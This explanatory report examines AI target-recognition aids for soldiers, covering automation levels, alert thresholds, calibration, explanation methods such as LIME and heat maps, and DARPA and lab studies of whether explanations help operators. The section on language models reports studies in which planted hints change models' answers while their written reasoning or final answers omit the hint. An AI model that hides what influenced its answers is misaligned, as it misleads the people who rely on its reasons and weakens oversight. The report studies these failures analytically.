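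These findings can both be right, because someone studying a map has time to read a number, while someone looking through a rifle sight may not. But a single number can leave out how much evidence the model has. A score of 0.5 could mean good evidence on both sides or hardly any evidence at all, and in the second case a soldier might want to move the drone closer. For this reason, *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* argues that automated identification should show the user ignorance as well as uncertainty.

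### How much the machine does

Researchers use levels of automation to describe how much of a task a machine does. One common scheme, used in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), divides a task into four stages, and a machine can do more or less of the work at each.

| Stage | What the machine could do in the tablet example |
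| --- | --- |
| Gathering information | Find the vehicle in the drone's video |
| Analysing it | Label the vehicle as probably hostile |
| Recommending a decision | Advise the soldier to pass it on as a target |
| Acting | Send it to the weapon crew |

Some automation usually helps. *Teammates Instead of Tools* compared several ways of dividing a target-identification task between people and software agents. People correctly identified more targets when the agents needed their consent to act, or when they could veto the agents' planned actions, than when they worked manually. Their workload and stress also differed depending on how the task was divided.

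To take over well when automation fails, a person needs situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Griffiths and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of experiments in which higher degrees of automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but left people less aware of the situation and worse at taking over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall.

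Griffiths and colleagues tested it with 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task. Half had a system that highlighted aircraft flying at the same height on converging paths and left the students to judge which pairs would come too close. The other half had a system that resolved these conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. Both systems missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts.

The students whose system did more of the work took 12.1 seconds longer than the others to resolve the conflicts it had missed, though they resolved about as many. They also trusted their system more. The expected reduction in workload was small and could have been due to chance.

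The soldier with the tablet has only twelve seconds. The students were not soldiers and their task was not targeting, so there is no reason to expect exactly the same delay in combat. But even a much shorter delay would use up a large part of those twelve seconds.

More automation does not always reduce people's awareness of the situation. In a 1999 experiment reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, letting the machine choose between options lowered people's workload and raised their situation awareness. People benefited most when the machine carried out the actions, but only while everything worked normally. When the system failed, people who had been relieved of that work recovered less well. In *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, by contrast, an automatically proposed route improved performance on the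 task, but people understood the situation less well than when they chose the route themselves.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings can predict performance in complex real work. They argue that researchers cannot deduce how complex systems behave from experiments on simple ones, and that design principles should come from studying complex systems directly. This is a good reason to distrust any general rule about the best level of automation and to hold field exercises. The problem of taking over from the machine remains, since a soldier still has to notice that it has failed.

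Better machines may make this harder. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* calls this the automation conundrum: the more reliable a system becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and step in effectively. The emergency stop that soldiers asked for would then be least dependable on the most reliable weapons.

### Who changes the level

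If no single level of automation suits every situation, the level can be allowed to change. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review from the Army's aeromedical laboratory, distinguishes two ways of doing this. In adaptable automation the operator changes the level, while in adaptive automation the system changes it, using signs such as the operator's heart rate, brain activity, eye movements or performance, or the phase of the mission. An ordinary autopilot is neither, because although the pilot can switch it on or off, the division of work stays fixed while it is on.

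On the tablet, adaptable automation might be a button that lets the soldier switch from seeing every moving object to seeing only probable hostile vehicles. An adaptive version might make the same switch after detecting that the soldier was falling behind. The Army laboratory's test software, described in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*, falls between the two. It lets people hand individual tasks to the machine with a mouse click, and can flash a light to suggest doing so when their performance drops.

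Adaptable automation keeps the operator in charge, but adjusting it is an extra task, and operators are most likely to need help when they have the least time to ask for it. This problem will matter more as each soldier supervises more machines, because someone responsible for several robots cannot keep adjusting all of them by hand. *Human Autonomy Teaming & the Information for Mixed Squads Laboratory* (Lane and Rexwinkle, 2023) compares the Abrams tank, which has four soldiers to one vehicle, with a planned generation of combat vehicles that would have fewer than one soldier per system.

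Adaptive automation removes that job, but the system has to know when to step in. One possible signal is workload, which the students rated on a ten-point scale every three minutes. For each point that it rose above their own average, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict that the automation had missed. However, an earlier experiment by the same research group found no effect of workload. It also found that people took over more slowly when their trust in the automation rose, while in the new experiment rising trust went with better results. A designer who had based triggers on the first experiment would have had to change them after the second.

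Soldiers in combat can hardly fill in a questionnaire every three minutes, so researchers are interested in measuring the body directly. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* cites studies in which air traffic controllers performed better when their brain signals controlled how much assistance they received. Griffiths and colleagues note that doubts remain about whether wearable sensors can measure mental states reliably.

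Every change of level also creates a handover. Vogl and colleagues recommend clear signals of when and why control is passing, with ample warning before the machine gives it back. There is time for that warning when a pilot is in cruise, but not when a soldier has 12 seconds to decide. For such short decisions, it seems safer to change the level only between engagements, so that the soldier always knows which tasks the machine is doing. Keeping the level fixed during an engagement also makes it easier to work out afterwards who was responsible. *Designing by Degree* argues that many levels-of-automation schemes fit poorly with the models people use to divide responsibility for decisions.

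In some units, someone other than the operator or the system decides what the system may do on its own. The commander of US Army Cyber Command said in October 2026 that its headquarters reviews daily and weekly what AI agents may do on their own (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). Commanders can also set limits on a system before a mission begins.

Lane and Rexwinkle describe a more ambitious kind of adaptation, in which soldiers would quickly retrain a system in the field without experts. This could help when the enemy changes its vehicles or camouflage. But retraining changes the model that the testers approved, so the Army would need a quick way to check the new version before anyone relied on it.

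### Turning risk tolerance into a number

A system also needs to know how much risk its users accept. Designers can build this into the alert threshold with the rule from the tablet example. With *p* as the probability that a vehicle is hostile, *C_false* as the cost of a false alarm and *C_miss* as the cost of a miss, an alert is worth raising when

*p* > *C_false* / (*C_false* + *C_miss*).

If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, the alert threshold is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.90. Suppose the unit then comes under attack and its commander decides that a miss now matters three times as much. The ratio falls to 3:1 and the threshold to 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. A vehicle that scores 0.80 would not have triggered an alert before the attack but does now, although neither the vehicle nor the model has changed.

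The formula can also be applied in reverse to the soldier survey. On average, the 22 soldiers who answered the confidence questionnaire wanted the AI to report 70 to 80 percent confidence before they acted. If they were weighing the two errors as the formula does, they were treating a wrong action as 2.3 to 4 times as bad as a missed target. In the open answers, however, some soldiers asked for no chance of friendly fire. No finite weighting of the two errors gives that result. It would take a threshold of 1, at which the system would report nothing unless it was certain. A well-calibrated model that reports 75 percent confidence is wrong one time in four. With so few respondents these figures are only suggestive, but they show that people can ask for a confidence level without accepting its error rate.

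This assumes that the model's scores are accurate. If only 70 percent of the vehicles it scores at 0.90 are hostile, three in ten of these alerts are false, when the commander expected one in ten. The table shows how this affects the decision, with the loss from one miss set to 1.

| Cost of a false alarm compared with a miss | Threshold | Expected cost of an alert at a true probability of 0.70 | Expected cost of silence |
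| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9:1 | 0.90 | 0.30 × 9 = 2.7 | 0.70 |
| 3:1 | 0.75 | 0.30 × 3 = 0.9 | 0.70 |

A vehicle scored at 0.90 reaches both thresholds, although staying silent would have been better in both cases. Alerting and staying silent are equally bad only if a false alarm is about 2.3 times (7/3) as bad as a miss. So a commander who sets the ratio to 9:1 gets a system that, for vehicles at the threshold, behaves as if the ratio were 2.3:1, and nothing on the screen would show this.

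Real errors can be larger. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental target-recognition program that did well in perfect conditions and very badly after a subtle change. Its real success rate was about 25 percent. If alerts scored at 0.90 were right only 25 percent of the time, the commander's setting would work as if a miss were three times as bad as a false alarm, even though the commander meant to count a false alarm as worse.

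The remedy is to test the model in conditions like those of the mission, count how often it is right at each score, and correct the scores or move the threshold. In the example, testers might find that vehicles are hostile 90 percent of the time only when the model scores them at 0.98. If no score is reliable enough, the system should not raise alerts under that commander's policy. Testers would have to repeat the check when conditions changed. Air Force Times reports Pentagon data showing that the accuracy of Maven, the military's object-recognition software, was roughly 60 percent overall but below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather.

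### Whose tolerance, and whose preference?

Somebody has to choose the ratio, and the people affected would choose different ones. A soldier near the road may fear a miss most, because a hostile vehicle could attack the unit. The commander also has to consider the rest of the mission and the rules for opening fire. The people in the vehicle suffer most of the harm from a false alarm but have no say in the ratio. If nobody deliberately chooses it, the software's default setting determines it. A default of 0.5, for example, means that a false alarm and a miss count as equally bad.

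The armaments laboratory has begun to look at how the commander's rules affect this. In a 10-person pilot, it asked what confidence soldiers would need under two standard rules. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", at anything not identified as friendly. Since commanders set these rules, a soldier should not be able to undo them by moving a slider on a tablet.

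The law of war is harder to turn into a threshold. It requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, and it prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Neither rule specifies how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one miss. The harm also depends on the vehicle, since a wrongly labelled bus may hold 40 people and a truck one. A score above the threshold therefore cannot establish that an attack is lawful.

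A sensible design would have at least two thresholds, one for drawing a soldier's attention to a vehicle and one for recommending an attack. The first can be low, because a false alarm takes only a few seconds of the soldier's attention, and soldiers could reasonably adjust it to suit their workload. The commander should set the second, within the law and with evidence from testing about what the scores mean, because a false alarm that leads to a recommendation to attack can kill people.

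Soldiers do not necessarily perform better with a setting they have adjusted to their liking. The students in the air traffic experiment trusted the system that left them slower to recover. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) found that letting people choose how much explanation to see made them no more accurate than a fixed setting did. Lafontaine's account of the drone trial quotes a squad leader calling target recognition "a game changer", but gives no figures for how many targets the system missed or how many of its detections were wrong.

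Soldiers' preferences are good evidence about things they can judge directly, such as whether a grip fits the hand or a menu takes too long. Preferences also matter because a unit may not use equipment it dislikes. But a soldier who uses a target-recognition system usually can't see the vehicles it missed, and may never find out that an accepted label was wrong. To find these errors, designers need a trial in which they know what every target is. The Army Research Laboratory scientists recommended that such trials include targets that the system fails to mark and harmless objects that it marks as threats.

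## How are explanations produced, and what can they show about a system?

Soldiers may hope that a recognition system's explanations will reveal mistakes they cannot see for themselves. Whether the explanations can do this depends partly on how engineers produce them, for example by testing the model with altered inputs or building a simpler model that imitates it.

### Ways to explain a label

The most direct approach is to use a model simple enough to read. Suppose the invented tablet gave a vehicle three points for tubes on its roof, two for leaving the road and minus two for towing a trailer, and raised an alert at four points. A soldier could check the sum, and the explanation would be faithful because it would be the calculation itself. But finding the tubes in the video usually takes a deep neural network. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes the alternative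 of explaining a complex model with a simpler one. This lets developers keep whichever AI technique performs best, but the explanation differs from how the system works.

The highlighted patch on the tablet is a heat map, which colours parts of a picture by their apparent influence on the output. Grad-CAM, a common method, calculates how strongly the score for "hostile" responds to small changes in the model's internal features, then highlights the areas where the influential features appear. The maps can be coarse. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, so the maps show a hand but not the edges of its fingers. A vehicle 32 pixels long and 16 wide in a drone's video would fill about two such cells, so the map could highlight its rear without showing whether the model had responded to a weapon, a ladder or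 a shadow.

Another method needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, or LIME. To explain the tablet's label, LIME would divide the picture into patches of similar pixels, grey out random patches to make many altered copies, and record the model's score for each copy. It would then fit a simple formula to those scores, giving more weight to the copies that differ least from the original. The explanation of a picture *x* is

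*ξ*(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of [ *L*(*f*, *g*, *π_x*) + *Ω*(*g*) ]

where:

- *f* is the model, and *f*(*x*) is its score for "hostile".
- *g* is a simple model that might imitate *f*, and *G* is the family of simple models that LIME considers, such as weighted sums of patches.
- *π_x* measures how close each altered copy is to *x*.
- *L* measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*.
- *Ω*(*g*) measures how complicated *g* is, for instance by the number of patches it uses.
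- "argmin" means that LIME picks the *g* with the lowest total.

For weighted sums, the imitation error is

*L*(*f*, *g*, *π_x*) = Σ *π_x*(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*)]²

where *z* is an altered copy and *z′* is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches are still visible in it. The closeness *π_x*(*z*) equals exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/*σ*²), where *D* is the distance between the two pictures and *σ* sets how quickly the weight falls as they grow apart.

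Even the best available formula can mislead. Suppose the model scores the vehicle 0.9 when both its cab and its rear are visible, and 0.1 otherwise. If all four combinations count equally, the best weighted sum is −0.1, plus 0.4 if the cab is visible and 0.4 if the rear is visible. The explanation therefore credits the rear with 0.4, although showing the rear without the cab adds nothing to the score. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that there may be no faithful simple formula in such cases, and suggest showing users an estimate of how well the formula fits. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the random sampling makes the explanation uncertain. LIME was also slow in 2016, taking around ten minutes to explain one prediction by a large image model. Hardware is much faster now, but the method still has to run the model many times for each picture.

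A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "without the roof tubes, this vehicle would have scored 0.4". Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, found such explanations hard to produce because people think about objects while image models work on pixels. For example, it might help to know that a car's software would have detected a pedestrian in brighter clothes, but there is no simple way to turn "brighter clothes" into a change of pixels.

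There are also usually many changes that would have altered the output, so the software has to choose which to show. Druce and colleagues borrow an example from philosophy in which flowers die because nobody watered them. Both the gardener and the Queen of England could have saved them, but only the gardener's failure seems to explain their death. In 2021 researchers had no general way to automate that judgement.

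Software can also explain a decision by showing similar past examples. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* describes a system for chest images that displayed cases with and without a collapsed lung, chosen to teach radiologists why the algorithm had reached its decision. The radiologists learned something about the algorithm, but they were better at predicting its answer than at identifying the condition themselves.

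Finally, a language model can give reasons in a sentence, such as "The vehicle has launch tubes and has turned towards the unit". This kind of explanation is the easiest to read, and it can mention movement, messages and maps as well as pixels. But the sentence may not describe the calculation that produced the label, and it may not even come from the same model. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the option of training a second network to write explanations without identifying the features that the original network used.

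### What a supervisor's display should contain

A soldier supervising a drone needs to know more than why it gave one vehicle a particular label. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) presents a model that sorts the information a supervisor needs into three levels.

| Level | What the display shows | Example for the tablet's drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
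| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed actions | "Searching the eastern road. Proposes reporting this vehicle." |
| 2 | Reasons, and the constraints on the plan | "The rear resembles a launcher. The battery allows one more pass." |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes, chances of success and uncertainty | "A closer pass would take 40 seconds and would probably settle the vehicle's type." |

Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action (level 1) and its likely outcome (level 3). This would leave out level 2, which contains the reasons, and reasons are what most people mean by an explanation. Chen and colleagues also expect workload to rise with the amount of information on the screen, though software can offset some of this by doing calculations the operator would otherwise do.

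A good display should lead people to trust an unreliable system less, and it can also let them correct the system. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) gives the example of a planning system that shows which constraints it considered. An operator who knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters can tell the system to ignore it. Without seeing the constraints, the operator might not realize the plan could be better.

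In the same paper's account of the robotic mule tests, the displays that helped people understand the robot did not significantly increase their workload. This is encouraging, but the mule was easier to explain than an image classifier. It chose its actions by ranking explicit priorities such as time and fuel, so the display could show the top one. A deep network that labels vehicles has no such ranking, so its designers would have to fill in level 2 with a heat map or another method that may or may not reflect how the network chose its label.

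### What DARPA's programme found

DARPA's explainable AI programme tried many of these methods between 2017 and 2021. Gunning and Aha describe its three technical approaches. In deep explanation, researchers changed neural networks so that the networks learned features people could understand or generated explanations themselves. In the second approach, researchers built interpretable models, whose structure people could follow. In model induction, they experimented on a finished model from the outside to infer a simpler approximation of it, as LIME does.

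Eleven teams developed explainable systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory oversaw the evaluation. The programme's designers wanted users to be able to answer questions such as "Why did it do that?", "When does it fail?" and "How do I correct an error?" To measure the effect of explanations, the evaluation plan compared people using a system that gave full, partial or no explanations, and people using a standard system that could not produce any.

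According to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), DARPA originally asked the psychology team for a computational model of explanation. That proved too difficult, so the team produced descriptive models instead. DARPA also dropped its plan to test every system on a common set of problems because a wider range seemed more valuable, but this made the results harder to compare.

Some teams found that their more explainable models were also more accurate, although DARPA had assumed they would be less accurate. This was apparently because training a system to explain its decisions can help it learn better features. In one project that Turek describes, software compared the parts of an image that led to a decision with the evidence the model had used in training, and revised the label if necessary. Accuracy at telling similar aircraft apart rose from 87.5 to 88.9 percent.

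About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers guided roughly 1,900 of them, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked through the experiments alone, many of them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Turek, who managed the programme in its later years, summarizes the findings:

- People preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave only decisions.
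- Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them.
- They were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and especially valuable in unusual cases.
- The mental effort of interpreting an explanation could make people perform worse.
- Letting users advise the system raised their trust well beyond what explanations alone achieved.

These findings have conflicting implications for the soldier with the tablet. An explanation should help most in cases like a strange vehicle that the software has mislabelled, but with 12 seconds to decide, the soldier has little time to interpret it. The summary does not give the size or frequency of the effects. The finding about wrong advice also does not hold everywhere, since *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which explanations failed to help 457 clinicians recognize a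 biased model.

The finding about advice comes from work on self-driving cars at the University of California, Berkeley, where written rules from users also made the driving safer. A soldier might use the tablet to tell the system that local farmers carry irrigation pipes on their roofs. Such advice could correct a mistake that an explanation can only reveal, but bad advice could just as easily create new mistakes.

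### Brittle agents and mistaken ideas about them

Druce and colleagues, a DARPA team, found that the behaviour of some systems has no sensible reasons behind it. They trained a program to play Amidar, an arcade game in which the player moves around a grid and avoids enemies. The program dodged enemies at the last moment and regularly finished all or most of the first level. The researchers wanted to explain its moves with counterfactuals such as "it turned west to avoid the enemy, and would have kept going if the enemy had not been there".

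The researchers could not get sensible explanations and at first suspected a fault in their method. Then they changed the game slightly, for example by removing enemies or marking parts of the board as already visited. The program's score collapsed, even when the changes made the game no harder. The program had memorized good moves for familiar situations but learned no general rule about enemies. They compared it to an actor who leaves the room because the script says so and does not know what to do in a scene outside the script.

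The researchers found the problem only because they tested the explanation against altered versions of the game. A less careful team could have watched the program dodge an enemy and written a convincing explanation of its tactics. The researchers' failure to explain the program was useful evidence that it would not cope with new conditions.

The same team later studied how people understand an AI partner. Players of the strategy game StarCraft II defended a base with two groups of marines and could hand one group to an AI. The researchers built faults into the AI so that it performed badly in about a third of the attacks. In one version, it stopped fighting whenever an enemy was in the lower left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

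Players quickly formed wrong ideas about the AI and held on to them. Some saw a few failures and decided it was terrible. Others thought it was "scared of the big enemies", or credited it with elaborate tactics when it was only attacking the nearest target. Some understood a correct explanation but still rejected it because they thought no human would fail that way.

After guided sessions with explanations, the players predicted the AI's behaviour better, made better choices about when to use it and scored higher. Some positioned their own marines to lure enemies away from the area that triggered the fault. The researchers found no significant improvement without the explanations.

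This is good evidence that explanations can teach people a system's operating limits, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers had planted faults that followed simple rules, while a real classifier may fail for many interacting reasons. The players studied the explanations in an after-action review, where they read them aloud and reflected on them with an experimenter's help. The researchers had ruled out explanations during play because the AI was too complex. The results therefore support using explanations in training more strongly than showing them to a soldier during an engagement.

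### Does a heat map show what drove the label?

An explanation can teach people about a model only if it is faithful, and nobody can judge its faithfulness just by looking at it. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) sets three separate requirements for a heat map: it should mark pixels that the classifier relies on, fall on the object, and change when the user asks about a different label. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) explains how a map can meet one requirement and fail another. Suppose the tablet's model calls vehicles hostile mainly because the hostile ones in its training pictures stood on dirt tracks. A map that highlighted the track would be faithful, but it would look like a mistake next to one that highlighted the vehicle.

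In the first systematic tests of heat maps, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) found that some maps hardly depended on what the model had learned, and Hooker and colleagues (2019) found that several methods ranked pixels little better than chance. Some recent maps do better. When *AgroVisNet* (2026), on crop diseases, and the study of sign language scrambled part of the trained model, the sharp highlights in their heat maps became almost uniform. This shows that the maps do not merely trace outlines in the picture, but it does not show that they mark everything that mattered.

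A more demanding check removes the most highlighted parts of the picture first and records how quickly the model's confidence falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) used this check to test seven heat-map methods on a model that classifies breast scans as malignant, benign or lesion-free. The table shows the model's average confidence during removal for three of the methods and for random removal. Lower figures suggest a more faithful map.

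| Order of removal | Patches painted black | Patches removed from the model's calculation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |

When the researchers painted the patches black, all three methods looked about as good as chance. This was probably because the scans no longer resembled anything the model had learned from, so it lost confidence whichever patches they covered. When they removed the patches from the calculation itself, every method beat chance, two of them clearly. The choice of test could therefore make the same heat map look worthless or fairly faithful. The heat maps' appearance didn't show how faithful they were either, because all the methods of this kind highlighted the lesion in a sample malignant scan but their scores differed widely.

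Well-designed tests can also disagree because they measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes removing the highlighted features from keeping only those features. Suppose the tablet's model scores a vehicle 0.9 if either the cab or the rear is visible, and the heat map highlights the rear. Hiding the rear leaves the score unchanged, which suggests that the rear did not matter. Hiding everything else also leaves it unchanged, which suggests that the rear was enough. Both results are right, and a soldier who sees only the highlighted patch will not know that the cab would have produced the same label.

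A faithful heat map can still be easy to misread. Afroogh and colleagues point out that models sometimes use a feature with no relation to the target to correct for something else. The tablet's model might use the brightness of the empty road to allow for shadows on the vehicle. A map that highlighted the road would be accurate, but a soldier would naturally take it to mean something on the road looked hostile.

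Afroogh and colleagues also argue more broadly against explaining complex models after the fact. If a simple explanation matched a complex model exactly, the model would be simple too, and nobody would need the explanation. Any simple explanation of a deep network must therefore leave something out or get something wrong, and users may not know which. They conclude that the field needs a new direction centred on verifying what systems do.

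The premise seems right, but the conclusion needs more support. A road map leaves out almost everything about a landscape, but drivers can still use it because it includes what they need. An incomplete explanation could be useful in the same way if somebody had checked that it included what the soldier needed, and the scan results show how hard that is to check.

### When a language model writes the reasons

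Researchers test a model's written reasons by planting a cue that might change its answer and checking whether the reasons mention it. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed that cues such as a suggested answer could change a language model's answers without appearing in its reasoning. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason step by step before answering. When a planted cue changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

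Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, asking each 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. That rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models, and model size made little difference.

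The kind of hint mattered more. The models' reasoning acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79 percent of the time, a professor's opinion 54 percent of the time, and a claim about the model's own earlier answer only 36 percent of the time. This pattern is bad for military use, where a senior officer's opinion or an earlier assessment is far more likely to influence a model than a stolen answer key.

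These percentages depend heavily on the method. A second way of judging the same cases put the overall figure at 82.6 percent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost twice its result in 2025, and Young thinks more explicit hints are part of the reason. The results show that written reasons often leave out a decisive influence, but they do not give a rate that would apply to a military system.

The final answers mentioned the hint less often than the reasoning did. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned it, compared with 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. A simpler possible explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the working. A soldier with 12 seconds would read the final answer at most.

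Suppose an analyst has attached a note saying "likely hostile" to the drone's picture. A language model adopts the analyst's view, then justifies it with a sentence about the shape of the vehicle's rear. The soldier becomes more confident because the two opinions look independent, although the model took its opinion from the analyst. Recent frontier models can also solve harder problems without visible reasoning than earlier models could, according to the UK's AI Security Institute in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

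### Four claims an explanation might support

If the highlighted patch on the tablet passes every test of faithfulness, the soldier has good grounds to believe that the system based its label on the rear of the vehicle. The patch does not show that the label is correct, that the input data are sound, or that the system will work in the next case.

| Claim | How it could be false while the patch is faithful | What would support it |
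| --- | --- | --- |
| The label is correct | The model did respond to tubes on the rear, but they are drainpipes | A closer look, a second sensor, or a record of how often such labels prove right |
| The input data are sound | The video is delayed, or the coordinates belong to another road | Time stamps, sensor checks and recent confirmation |
| The system will work in the next case | The next vehicle faces the drone, so its rear is out of sight | Tests with many vehicles, angles and weather conditions |

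The gap between the first claim and the others comes from how software calculates a heat map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* writes the result as *φ*(*f*, *x*), where *f* is the model and *x* is the input. The formula does not include what the vehicle really is. Two trucks may look identical from above even though one has rockets under its tarpaulin and the other has pipes. Given the same picture, the same model produces the same label, score and patch, so no heat map can tell the trucks apart, however faithful it is.

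The breast-scan study shows that an explanation's faithfulness is separate from the model's correctness. The study's model put only 57 percent of the test scans in the right category. Poolpol and colleagues point out that an explanation should reflect a model's decisions however well the model performs. A faithful explanation of a poor classifier would show how it reached its wrong answers.

Bad input is even harder to detect from an explanation. If the tablet combined the video with a database that listed a nearby building as a military depot, its explanation might be that the vehicle had just left a depot. This would accurately describe the basis for the label, even if the army had abandoned the building years earlier and the database was out of date. A soldier who already knew the area could notice the error, but to anyone else the outdated entry would look like another reason to accept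 the label.

A local explanation of a system's output in one case does not cover what the system will do in the next. Ribeiro and colleagues note that features can matter for one input without mattering for the model's behaviour in general. The Amidar program is the extreme case, because its behaviour in one situation revealed almost nothing about what it would do in a slightly different one.

An explanation can still give a person reason to doubt an output. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was 94 percent accurate on test data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism category. Anyone who saw this would expect the classifier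 to fail on messages from other sources, despite its high test accuracy.

A reasonable-looking explanation gives much weaker support in the other direction. On the road where about 32 of every 100 alerts scored at 0.9 are correct, suppose the patch falls on the vehicle in 80 percent of the correct alerts and 70 percent of the wrong ones. It then falls on the vehicle in about 26 correct alerts and 48 wrong ones, so a soldier who sees a sensible patch should raise their estimate of the chance that the label is right from 32 percent to only 35 percent. If the patch falls elsewhere, the chance drops to 24 percent. These rates are invented, but for any system, a sensible explanation is informative only to the extent that it accompanies correct outputs more often than wrong ones.

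Similar past examples can do better, because they add facts from outside the model and the picture. If the tablet showed the 20 most similar vehicles from its field trials and only seven had been hostile, the soldier would have direct evidence about whether to believe the label. That evidence would still depend on conditions in the trials resembling those on the present road.

People can also know that something works without being able to explain how. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have prescribed safely for decades although nobody fully understands how it works. They argue that testing can justify relying on AI in the same way. The comparison is weaker in war, because an enemy will change its camouflage to defeat target recognition, whereas illnesses do not adapt to painkillers. A faithful explanation can help with this problem, even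 though it cannot show that a label is correct. If testers know that the model depends on the tubes at the rear, they can predict that covering them with a tarpaulin might defeat the model, and test this before an enemy tries it.

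## Do explanations help operators tell good advice from bad?

If sensible explanations accompany correct advice more often than wrong advice, an operator could use them to tell good advice from bad. To test whether people do this, experimenters give them advice from an imperfect aid, with more explanation in some conditions than in others. They then count how often people accept the advice when it is right and when it is wrong.

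Judging an explanation takes both counts. Suppose the invented tablet gives a soldier 100 labels, of which 80 are correct.

| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct labels accepted (of 80) | 72 (90%) | 78 (97.5%) |
| Wrong labels accepted (of 20) | 10 (50%) | 14 (70%) |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 72 + 10 = 82 | 78 + 6 = 84 |

With the explanation, the soldier rejects six fewer correct labels but accepts four more wrong ones. The soldier therefore makes two more right decisions, but the explanation does more harm than good if accepting a wrong label is more than 1.5 times as bad as rejecting a correct one. A commander who thinks it is nine times as bad would be better off without the explanation.

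The result also depends on how often the aid is right. On the road where only about 32 in 100 alerts are correct, a soldier with the same acceptance rates would make about 63 right decisions without the explanation and about 52 with it.

Researchers often combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity, written *d′*, which rises as people get better at telling right advice from wrong. A second measure, *c*, captures how inclined they are to accept any advice. If *H* is the rate of accepting correct advice and *F* the rate of accepting wrong advice, then

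*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

where *z* converts a rate into a distance on the bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.9) is 1.28. A lower *c* means a stronger inclination to accept. In the example, *d′* rises from 1.28 to 1.44 and *c* falls from −0.64 to −1.24. A researcher could truthfully report that the explanation raised both accuracy and sensitivity, even though the soldier now accepts 70 percent of the wrong labels instead of 50 percent.

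### Choosing between two vehicles

Much of the best evidence comes from one laboratory, at the University of Western Australia. Its researchers use a computer task in which a person chooses one of two uncrewed vehicles to search an area. A map shows how long each vehicle would take to get there, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it would use. Lower numbers are better, and each mission gives the three numbers different weights, such as 80, 10 and 10 percent. Symbols on the map mark conditions such as rain or traffic, which change a vehicle's numbers if they lie on its route.

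A program called the Recommender does the same calculations and recommends one vehicle as Plan A. The participant accepts Plan A or picks the other vehicle, Plan B. The Recommender sometimes leaves out a condition or miscalculates its effect, for instance by adding 10 minutes to a journey when it should add 14.

In the usual comparison, a low-transparency display shows only how much weight the Recommender gave to each number. A high-transparency display adds bar graphs of each vehicle's scores, with a symbol for every condition the Recommender considered and the amount it added or subtracted. A participant can find the mistakes by comparing the graph with the map. For example, the graph may be missing a symbol or show a 10 instead of a 14.

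This explanation is much better than the highlighted patch on the tablet because it shows the calculation on the same screen as the data needed to check it. If people still accept wrong advice here, a heat map is unlikely to stop a soldier from doing so.

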